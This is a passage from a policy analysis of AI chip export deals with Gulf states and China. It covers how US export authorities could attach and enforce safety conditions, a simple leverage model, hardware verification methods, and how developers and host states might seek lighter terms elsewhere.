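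The new chips could change this quickly. A GB300 can perform roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. If Humain ran its approved 35,000 chips at 40% of that speed, a realistic efficiency for a large training run, it would pass the EU threshold in a little over three days and the Californian one in about 33 days. Humain would have no duties under EU law for a model of that size offered only in the Middle East, and California would struggle to enforce its law against a Saudi state company. A condition in Humain's chip licence might be the only safety rule from outside Saudi Arabia that applied to the model.

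A condition of this kind would still have gaps. Conditions on chips exported to the UAE would probably have missed both Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute trained on Amazon's cloud, and Jais, which G42 trained in the United States. G42 may change groups in 2027 if it becomes a US company to keep its place on the UAE list.

Chinese companies have a strong reason to rent capacity abroad. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A foreign data centre now needs a licence to supply Chinese companies on a large scale. BIS could attach a safety condition to that licence, but it has so far treated these customers purely as a security problem. Refusing the licence would slow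 a Chinese developer down without making its models safer. No compute deal can reach a developer that trains in China on Huawei chips, although the EU's Act still applies to any model it offers in Europe.

Chinese models can also run on American chips without their developers renting any. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American infrastructure helps these models spread. Once a developer has published its model's weights, an operator in Riyadh can download them and serve the model to local businesses. A rule based on where the customer has its headquarters would not apply, since no customer is Chinese. But a safety condition on the operator could require tests of any sufficiently capable model before the operator runs it, whoever trained it. This is probably the clearest case where controlling the chips achieves something a duty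 on the developer can't.

### How large are the deals?

Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up, since nearly all advanced chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's October 2026 figures, puts the US share of newly acquired computing power at 78% in the first half of 2026, above its average since 2022. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. The combined share of all other countries, including the Gulf states, seems to be shrinking.

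Estimates of the world's total AI compute vary. Stanford HAI (2026) puts it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing 3.3-fold a year. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI data from July 2026 on more than 60 very large data centres. Three of the top 60 are in China. All the sites together represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the AI compute in use, which implies a world total of around 44 million. The true total may be lower because some of the sites are still under construction.

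The table compares the Gulf deals with the 44 million total. It counts a GB300 as 2.5 H100s and an A100 as just under a third of one, based on their peak speeds. Using Stanford HAI's total instead would make every percentage about 2.6 times as high.

| Deal | Chips | H100-equivalents (approx.) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's UAE licences, 2024 and 2025 | 81,900 A100-equivalents | 26,000 | 0.06% |
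| G42 and Humain approvals, November 2025 | 70,000 GB300-equivalents | 175,000 | 0.4% |
| Qatar deal, through 2028 | 300,000, if similar to GB300s | 750,000 | 1.7% |
| UAE plan, each year (reported by Reuters' sources) | 500,000, if similar to GB300s | 1,250,000 | 2.8% |

A GB300 module contains two processors. If the Commerce Department counts each module as a single chip, the figures for G42 and Humain double.

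The percentages also compare future deliveries with a past total. If the world total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, Qatar's full quota of GB300s would be about 0.1% of it by the end of 2028. Growth will probably slow before then, since the Carnegie Endowment already puts worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion for 2026. Qatar may also receive better chips than GB300s. Either change would raise its share, but the long-term share still looks small. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have 21 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2031, about 5% of the world total. On those numbers, the full five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi would have a little over 1%.

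These are shares of all AI compute, and Epoch AI has found that the top frontier developers leave a lot of it unused. Frontier training is even more concentrated. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's data on notable models up to August 2026, shows the United States and China with nearly all of the estimated training compute. The data sort models by their developers' countries, so a model that OpenAI trained in Abu Dhabi would count as American. The chart is therefore good evidence that host-state developers do very little frontier training, but it doesn't show how much American developers do abroad.

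### A small share or an important gap?

These figures could suggest that compute deals matter little for safety. Conditions in all the Gulf deals together would cover a few percent of the world's computing power, and most of the frontier developers using that share would be American companies that California and the EU already regulate. On this reading, strengthening the rules for developers in the United States, where most of the chips are, would do more to make frontier models safer.

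However, a deal's share of world compute may be a poor measure of its value. A safety condition adds most where no other rule applies, and a state-owned developer building models for its own region or army may have no outside safety duties. One dangerous model could do great harm even if it used a tiny fraction of the world's chips. The Gulf's share might also grow faster than forecast. Carnegie calls the American lead fragile because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly limit building in the United States, while the Gulf states offer developers energy and capital.

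The first reading is right about frontier training today. Gulf deals could not replace rules on American developers at home, so on present figures a regime built only from such deals would fail the test of wide coverage. The second reading is right that there is a gap, but it will matter much more if host-state developers start training models near the frontier, and there is little sign of that yet. Washington may also be reluctant to impose safety duties on partners it wants to keep away from Chinese suppliers, especially for military uses. Humain is the most practical place to start. It has enough chips to train a much larger model than any Gulf developer has needed so far, and it will need a licence for further shipments unless BIS gives Saudi Arabia the same treatment as the UAE.

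## Can the conditions be enforced and checked?

If BIS wrote a testing duty into Humain's next chip licence, Humain would have little reason to comply unless a breach was likely to be discovered and the consequences would be worse for it than doing the tests. Audits, court cases and BIS's own statistics give a fair idea of how well security conditions meet these two requirements, but there is almost no evidence for safety conditions because none appear in the published licence terms. The best starting point is therefore how BIS enforces its existing conditions.

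### From agreement to penalty

BIS has nothing to enforce under a framework between two governments until it issues a licence to an exporter or puts a company on an approved list. It then has to find out what happens at the data centre from any reports the licence requires, tips and intelligence, and visits by its officials.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how these visits work. Specialists go through shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to pick out risky shipments. An export control officer then visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and the buyer is using them as intended. The specialist rates the result "favorable", "unfavorable" or "unverified". An unverified rating means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access.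 A company rated unfavourable or unverified should go on a watch list, so that officials look more closely at its next licence application. An unfavourable rating should also start a preliminary investigation.

American exporters have the most to fear from penalties for violations. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, BIS's enforcement chief, Peters (2026), told Congress that the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. BIS had just fined Applied Materials the maximum, $252 million, for selling chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List, but Peters still thought the limits too low to deter violations. They could be much too low for a safety duty such as incident reporting, because a missed report has no obvious transaction value and a company might argue that it can be fined no more than $374,000.

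BIS mostly has to enforce conditions on a foreign operator by refusing it further goods. It can deny licences, add the operator to the Entity List or remove it from an approved list. At the end of 2025, BIS removed three facilities in China from its validated end-user list, which lets approved buyers receive certain goods without a licence (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls*, 2026). But it did this to close what it regarded as a loophole in its policy, not to punish a breach. It is still unclear whether BIS would remove a strategic partner such as G42 for breaking a promise.

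Conditions can also weaken without any breach if the government changes them. GAO, the audit office of Congress, recommended in 2025 that the Commerce Department consult the other reviewing departments before it changes the conditions of a licence, and Commerce agreed. Otherwise, Commerce could remove a safety condition that the Energy Department had asked for without the Energy Department knowing.

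### The January 2026 rule on exports to China

BIS's January 2026 rule on exporting the H200 and similar or weaker chips to China is a useful example because its conditions are public. BIS previously presumed that it would deny licenses for these exports. Under the rule, it reviews applications case by case if the exporter supplies a set of certifications, and otherwise still presumes denial.

A chip qualifies only if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its "total processing performance", a measure that combines its speed with the precision of its calculations, is below 21,000. BIS could check some of the main conditions much more easily than others.

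| Condition | Evidence available to BIS |
|---|---|
| The chip is no more powerful than the exporter states | An independent laboratory tests a sample from each shipment in the United States |
| China and Macau receive no more than half as much of the product, by performance, as US customers | The exporter's sales records |
| The sale does not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from them | The exporter's supporting data |
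| No military or weapons use, including by remote users | The operator's customer checks and its list of remote users from eight countries |
| Model weights trained on rented chips go only to users named in the application, unless BIS agrees | The exporter's assurance, based on what the operator tells it |

The evidence is weaker for conditions further down the table. A laboratory can measure a chip while it is still in the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial stake in the deal, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. But the exporter can only pass on a Chinese operator's account of who has received a model. BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it deems appropriate, but the rule sets no inspection schedule.

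The rule's condition on model weights comes closest to regulating models, but it is a security condition because it restricts who may have a model, regardless of what the model can do. Still, the rule's use of an independent laboratory would be a reasonable pattern for a safety condition. BIS could require a qualified evaluator with no stake in the developer to certify a model before its release. The difficulty is that the laboratory tests the chips before they leave American control, whereas the developer trains the model after the chips have arrived.

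The rule had been little used by April, when the Commerce Secretary told senators that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). The conditions may have been too strict for buyers or exporters, or politics on either side may have delayed sales. Either way, after three months there was no evidence of how well BIS could enforce the rule.

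### How leverage changes after delivery

A host that accepts a condition in order to get chips may be less willing to honor it once the chips are running. In a simple model of this problem, *g* is what the host gains by breaking the condition, *p* is the chance that the supplier detects the breach, and *V* is the discounted value to the host of the remaining deliveries. The model assumes that a supplier that detects a breach cancels all later deliveries but cannot recover chips it has already delivered.

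A host that keeps the condition gets *V*. A host that breaks it gets *g* for certain, and gets the later deliveries only if the supplier fails to notice, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. The host therefore does at least as well by keeping the condition if

*V* ≥ *g* + (1 − *p*)*V*, which simplifies to *g* ≤ *pV*.

In an example with three yearly deliveries worth 100 each, the detection chance is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9 per year. After the first delivery, the remaining two are worth 90 + 81 = 171, so the host keeps the condition if it would gain no more than half of that, 85.5, by breaking it. After the second delivery, the limit is 45. After the last, it is zero, so within the model the host has no reason to keep any condition it would gain from breaking.

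The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the following variations show. Each changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

| Version of the model | Limit after first delivery | After second | After last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 85.5 | 45 | 0 |
| Detection chance of 0.05 instead of 0.5 | 8.6 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Supplier cancels after only half of the breaches it detects | 42.8 | 22.5 | 0 |
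| Each delivery wears out after five years and the host wants an equal replacement | 165.5 | 133.9 | 98.8 |

Replacement chips make the largest difference. If the host expects to come back for one new generation, the limit after the last original delivery is higher than the limit after the first delivery in the basic version. This assumes that the host will still want American chips in five years. Strictly, *V* should measure how much better those chips are than the best alternative the host could buy. If a Chinese supplier could offer 80% of the value, *V* would fall by 80%, and so would every limit in the table. Huawei's small output makes such an offer unlikely for now.

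Software support provides weaker leverage. If it were worth 10 a year to the host for the five years after the last delivery, the threat of losing it would raise the final limit from zero to about 18. Even that figure may be too high, because chips keep running on the software they already have.

When approvals have an expiry date, a company loses its approval if nobody acts. G42's place on the approved list lapses in April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, so G42 has to satisfy officials again to stay on it, and BIS doesn't need the political will to expel it. But the expiry affects only chips that G42 has yet to receive. To cover delivered chips too, the approval would have to be a permission to keep operating them.

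American law goes some way towards this by forbidding anyone to use or service controlled goods knowing that an export violation has occurred in connection with them. But the government has been reluctant to go that far with chips. In May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad require a licence. The same guidance let companies keep operating the chips they had already bought, according to *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. This matches the model's assumption that delivered chips stay where they are, even for the buyers that worry Washington most.

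The model also treats the host as the party that breaks the condition. With a safety condition, the developer would often be a tenant of the host. If the tenant skipped a test, it would gain, but the host would lose its next delivery. The host would therefore have a reason to police its tenants, but it could do so only if it could see what they were doing.

Some safety duties are also more tempting to break than others. Testing a model costs little compared with training it, so even a modest threat might be enough to secure the tests. An order to halt a model that has crossed a risk threshold could deprive the developer of its main product. The supplier might also be less willing to cancel a large sale over a missing test report than over chips that turned up in China. If so, the threat of cancellation would be a weaker deterrent against breaking a safety condition than a security condition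 in the same deal, even if both violations were equally likely to be detected.

### What smuggling and inspections suggest about detection

In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prosecutors accuse three men, including Wally Liaw, co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, of diverting servers with advanced chips to China. According to Gizmodo's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling $2.5 Billion of AI Tech*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the men's direction in 2024 and 2025. It allegedly sent at least $510 million worth, repackaged in unmarked boxes, to China over a few weeks in spring 2025.

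Prosecutors say the conspirators prepared for inspections by setting out dummy servers to mislead Super Micro's compliance team and American officials, and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) adds that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers on one visit, after the real equipment had allegedly gone. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that one defendant, the contractor Willy Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is a fugitive.

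Investigators uncovered this scheme, but about ten months passed between the spring shipments and the charges. A host in the model could receive another delivery in that time.

Other cases also involve routes through third countries. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to send millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) cites Operation Gatekeeper, a December 2025 US investigation into a network responsible for at least $160 million in exports to China and Hong Kong. Prosecutions don't show how much smuggling goes undetected.

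The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few people to carry out checks. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 records 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, covering every kind of controlled goods. Officers posted abroad carried out about 88% of them. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put their number at 12 in June 2025, which would mean around 135 checks each in a year. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before BIS granted a licence, even though that is when the supplier has the most leverage.

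The record for China and Hong Kong is worse. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS selected 174 shipments for a check after delivery in fiscal year 2024, out of nearly 1.8 million exports, or about one in 10,000. This ratio exaggerates the problem, since most exports are harmless and BIS picks the risky ones, but the audit also found failures in the checks BIS selected. Of 642 approved over five years, 99 were still open long after they should have been closed, including 23 that BIS had never carried out. In 13 other cases, BIS had not put companies with bad results on its watch list until the auditors asked. BIS's managers didn't know about the backlog, partly because their software could not alert them to overdue checks.

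These failures matter for the model because *p* has to cover every step from the breach to the decision to cancel. If an officer finds an empty server hall but the result sits in a database for two years, the inspection deters nobody.

Critics say enforcement has got weaker since. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wrote that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. She also complained that licence decisions took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS's own figures put the 2024 average at 60 days, so most of the slowdown came under the previous administration. The lack of new listings is a stronger criticism, since the Entity List is one of the few penalties that reach foreign companies.

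BIS points to the roughly $324 million in civil and criminal penalties it imposed in 2025, compared with $16 million the year before. It may also soon have more staff. Congress raised the agency's budget by 23% for 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* reports that BIS has asked for $450 million for 2027, up from $235 million, including funding for 40 more officers abroad. It had 12 officers abroad in 2025.

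Detection in the Gulf should be easier than these global figures suggest. The chips go to a few very large, known sites, which are much easier to watch than a reseller with a warehouse. An officer stationed in the UAE could visit all the sites in that country. But the Super Micro case shows why inspectors shouldn't rely on counting boxes. Inspectors who wanted to be sure would have to see the servers running and check the identity of the chips inside. The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* argues that diplomatic assurances cannot settle the doubts about G42, and that outsiders need to be able to verify its operations, ownership and partnerships independently.

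### Which methods of checking exist?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical and administrative mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table groups the ones most relevant to compute deals.

| Method | What it could establish | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Whether declared chips are present | In use, on a small scale |
| Tenant and billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Cloud companies already keep them; sharing between companies is a proposal |
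| Chip registry | Who should have each chip, and where | Proposal; needs engineering but no new science |
| Location verification | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner says | Proposal; software versions are the nearest to use |
| Workload classification | Whether chips are training an AI model | Works with cooperative operators; unproven against evasion |
| On-chip metering and off-switches | How much computing a chip has done; whether it may continue | Needs research and development |

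A registry would give each advanced chip an identity and record its movements from the factory to its destruction. This is practical because few factories make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined how well the checks in eight proposals for international AI agreements would work if dangerous models came to need less compute. Tracking new chips and watching known sites would still work. Finding hidden sites would fail first, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. Satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s.

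Epoch AI's figures also show why a registry would be useful. Epoch had traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. A record of every chip sold under a compute deal would at least give the supplier a starting point for tracing any that went missing.

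Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. If a server in Abu Dhabi receives the reply within two milliseconds of sending the message, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away, so it isn't in China. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The method would have exposed the dummy servers, which had no chips to answer. It fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key and uses it to answer from another machine. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this the main security problem.

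Tenant records could show when a testing duty is likely to have begun. Cloud companies already log chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing. If a tenant had used all of Humain's approved chips for five weeks, a regulator could work out from these records that it might have passed California's threshold, without seeing any of the tenant's code. A tenant could hide a large training run by dividing it among several cloud companies, unless those companies compared their records.

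Workload classification is meant to distinguish training from other uses through signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those results came from operators who had no reason to disguise their work, and no one has systematically tested the method on tenants who do disguise it. Scher and Thiergart expect classification to be difficult when a state wants to cheat, unless inspectors also get temporary access to the code.

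On-chip mechanisms would increase the supplier's leverage the most. In one proposed scheme, a chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its digital licence expired. Delivered chips would then need the supplier's continuing approval to run normally, so the limit in the model would no longer fall to zero after the last delivery.

These mechanisms would probably come too late for the present deals. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them, while Qatar's quota runs out in 2028. Host states would also object to giving Washington an off-switch for their national infrastructure, which Ansari regards as the main obstacle to remote disablement. A supplier that insisted on an off-switch might lose the sale, so the stronger leverage would apply to fewer chips.

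### Why it is easier to count chips than to check a model

An inspector can check the number of chips on a site against the supplier's delivery records, without trusting the host. No such record exists for a model, which is a file that a developer can copy or alter at any time.

If Humain reported that its latest model had passed a test of whether it would help with biological weapons, an outside party would need to establish three things, according to Scher and Thiergart. The first is that Humain tested the same model it deployed. The second is that the testing was secure for both sides, so that Humain could not tamper with the results and the evaluators could not steal the model. The third is that the test itself was sound, and they describe the science of evaluation as still in its early stages.

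Even an honest test result can quickly go out of date. Developers adjust finished models by fine-tuning them, or training them further on new data. Ansari notes that this typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. Humain could pass the test, fine-tune the model so that it no longer refused dangerous requests, and release it the following week. The extra work would hardly show up in power readings or tenant records, and it would not require moving any chips.

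Some chips have a secure area that runs only code both sides have approved. It can produce a digital fingerprint of the model, so an evaluator could check whether the tested and deployed versions were identical without seeing the weights. Ansari rates this use as still needing research. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state, which is a serious concern when the developer is a state-owned company with physical control of the hardware.

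Until the technology improves, giving inspectors and evaluators access could partly make up for its limits. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often replace missing technical tools, and that interviews and whistleblower protection would help verify a wide range of claims. A licence could require Humain to let outside evaluators test a model before release, then repeat the tests without warning on the version that customers use. A large difference between the two results would be good evidence that the model had changed. This would not work as well for models that Humain used only internally or supplied to the Saudi armed forces, because evaluators would need Humain to give them access.

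BIS would need help to run such a system. Its budget request for 2027 includes 38 specialised engineers, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* describes their work as licence decisions and technical testimony in criminal cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more relevant expertise.

A halt would be the easiest safety duty to check, at least if it means shutting down a whole site, because inspectors can see that the power is off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the most reliable last resort for the same reason. It is much harder to confirm that one model has stopped while others keep running on the same chips. Incident reporting may be the hardest duty to check from outside. An inspector can find that a server is missing by checking the site against delivery records, but a developer that doesn't report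 an incident leaves no gap in any record, so BIS would probably have to hear about it from a victim or an employee.

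## How could developers and host states shop for lighter terms?

Even a safety condition that inspectors could check perfectly would achieve little if developers could do the same work elsewhere on lighter terms. Lawyers call this forum shopping. To get lighter terms, a developer could move a training run, a tenant could rent chips in another country, a company could change its nationality, or a host state could use one supplier's offer to negotiate with another. Chinese companies have rented chips abroad that American security rules stop them from buying. No one is known to have done any of these things to avoid a safety condition, but the published government deals contain no safety conditions to avoid.

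### Moving a training run

A developer would save money by moving a training run to a host state without a safety condition if meeting the condition costs more than the move, whatever the run's total budget. In an invented example, a developer plans a $1 billion run in a host state whose deal includes a safety condition. Another host state has suitable chips free and no such condition, and moving the run there would cost $30 million. If the condition requires tests that cost $10 million, the developer would lose $20 million by moving. If it requires waiting for official approval, and the wait costs $150 million in idle chips and lost sales, the developer would gain $120 million by moving.

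Small changes to the example can reverse the result.

| Version of the example | Expected cost of staying | Expected cost of moving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, one run | $10m | $30m | Stay |
| Delay, one run | $150m | $30m | Move |
| Tests on each of four runs, after a single move | $40m | $30m | Move |
| Delay, with a 50% chance that the new host imposes it too | $150m | $105m | Move |
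| Delay, with a 90% chance that the new host imposes it too | $150m | $165m | Stay |

A developer that plans several runs can spread the cost of one move over all of them, so even cheap tests might eventually lead it to leave. It has less reason to move if the new host state might impose the same condition. If moving costs $30 million and the condition costs $150 million, an 80% chance of facing the condition again brings the expected cost of moving to 30 + 0.8 × 150 = $150 million, the same as staying.

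The incentive to move also depends on how long a developer must wait for an answer. If waiting costs $50 million a month, moving pays once the wait exceeds about 18 days. An authority that reliably answered within two weeks would remove that incentive, at least for a single run, so it would be worth paying for enough staff to meet that deadline.

$30 million is probably too low an estimate for moving a run already under way, because few data centres have enough linked chips free at short notice. But a company choosing where to build its next data centre has nothing to move, and lighter terms could determine its choice between two otherwise similar hosts. If safety conditions affect location, they will probably affect where companies build new sites first.

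Developers already train models outside their home countries. G42 trained Jais in the United States, though probably because its partner Cerebras had machines there rather than to get lighter terms. An American developer would also gain less from moving than the example suggests, because California's law would still apply to it, as would the EU's for any model it sold in Europe. A state-owned developer subject to neither law would have more incentive to move.

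### Renting from abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could usually rent one legally in another country. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS published an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and repeated that view in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore sell a Beijing company time on a restricted chip without the licence an exporter needed to ship that chip to Beijing.

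Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, is the best-documented user of this gap. Stanciuc (2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*) reports that US officials were already studying how Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips overseas in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. By early November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia capacity in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). According to Tom's Hardware (*Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*), it mainly wanted chips for running models but also asked about training clusters.

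Other Chinese companies hurried to reserve capacity when they began to expect a crackdown. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed people, describes a major cloud provider discussing whether to lock in chips abroad and smaller laboratories considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia. The companies were worried about the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate cloud access to restricted technology. The House of Representatives had passed it by 369 to 22 in January, and it was still before the Senate.

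The administration acted first, with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS put it on public display. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

The rule controls the chips, not the rental service. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each.

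This is a small amount by frontier standards. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk and more than ten years to reach California's. A tenant could try to stay below the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several operators, but the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work between them as a unified whole. A training run spread over several sites would probably need such links. Splitting the order looks more useful for serving a finished model, since each site can answer requests separately.

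The licence requirement for later changes of use applies even to an operator that was not involved in the original chip sale. Operators that already had large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". As with other conditions, this threat is weakest against an operator that has all the chips it wants. Recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies are exempt, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

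In the week of the announcement, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The company usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas capacity, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). These reports rely largely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with each other and with the timing of the rule.

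Chinese developers were looking for chips, not lenient safety rules, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence of how developers would respond to safety conditions. It does show how mobile a tenant can be. Within one month, Moonshot was reportedly enquiring in Europe and had a deal in Indonesia. If a testing duty applied only to data centres in Abu Dhabi, a tenant that found it expensive could also enquire elsewhere.

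To prevent shopping for lighter terms, BIS could try to require tests of large models wherever the exported chips are, just as the existing rule applies to data centres in every foreign country. Operators would find a testing requirement harder to apply than the existing rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's demand for "robust due diligence" on customers, including their indirect owners. An operator can investigate ownership through company records, but no comparable record shows whether a tenant's safety tests were any good.

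### Changing a company's nationality

A rule that depends on where a company has its headquarters gives the company a reason to set up or move elsewhere. The simplest way to avoid such a rule is to open a foreign subsidiary. The United States has tried to block this since November 2023 by basing the licence requirement on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

That requirement became unclear through an accident of drafting. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the Biden administration moved the main part of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, in January 2025. When the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new system, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied. In guidance dated 31 May 2026,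 BIS (2026) confirmed that it did. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports a dispute over whether Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Blackwell chips without licences in the meantime. A single supplier's rules caused this confusion, so having only one supplier does not guarantee clear terms.

The supplier is itself asking G42 and its subsidiary Core42 to change nationality. Under the UAE rule of July 2026, to keep their licence-free access to chips, they must either become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply as any new applicant would.

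The Federal Register text doesn't define a US company, so G42 might satisfy the rule by incorporating in the United States, or it might have to move its headquarters or find American owners. It is also unclear whether becoming a US company is enough. The rule's preamble suggests that the companies need to apply only if they fail to become American, but a note in the list itself ends their approval on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. G42 would be wise to get that notice even if it becomes a US company.

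G42 could get better terms if it became a US company. The entries for the eight US companies on the list have no expiry date, and those companies can also receive other controlled goods, such as thermal cameras for guarding data centres, under a licence exception that G42's entry does not include. BIS would have to move G42 into that group, which the rule does not guarantee. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, it could also expand into Southeast Asia under the November rule's exemption for US companies, which requires monthly reports instead of licences.

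Investors have long restructured companies to qualify for a favourable treaty, and restructuring an AI company could similarly change which safety terms apply to it. If BIS had written a testing duty into its approval of G42 as a foreign company, that duty might lapse when G42 became American, even if its managers, data centres and models stayed the same. But American courts and agencies would have more power over an American parent company than over one in Abu Dhabi. If Congress later passed a safety law for American developers, G42 would probably have to obey it.

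In December 2026 the deadline was still four months away. The rule spells out the benefits of converting, but the loss of a safety condition is hypothetical because G42's published approval has none. The risk would be smaller if any future safety condition were attached to the chips or the site, so that it stayed in force when the owner changed nationality.

### Playing one supplier against another

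A host state can seek lighter terms by threatening to buy its chips elsewhere. For large quantities of AI chips, the main alternative to American suppliers is Huawei, which has had little to export. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and deliver most or all of them inside China. Huawei's best chip at the time was about four-fifths as fast as an H100. If all 200,000 had been that fast, their combined computing power would have been about an eighth of what the UAE was reportedly due to receive from the United States each year.

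Huawei's output has probably grown since then, but it is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. Chinese developers are short of chips and compete with foreign buyers for whatever Huawei makes. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's chips could violate American export law, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology.

Malaysia's experience suggests that the alternative was weak. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. Even if the plan had gone ahead, 3,000 chips would have been far too few to train a frontier model.

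The Gulf states have nevertheless kept their ties with China. The Washington Institute describes Saudi Arabia as seeking control over every layer of its AI technology while working with both American and Chinese companies. A host might win lighter terms by threatening to switch to Chinese suppliers, even if it could not switch completely. If American officials cared enough about keeping Huawei out of the Gulf, they might give up a safety condition to prevent even a small first sale. There is no public evidence that this has happened. In the clearest documented bargain, over Microsoft's investment in G42, the pressure worked in Washington's favour.

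China may also attach conditions. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Until a final list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

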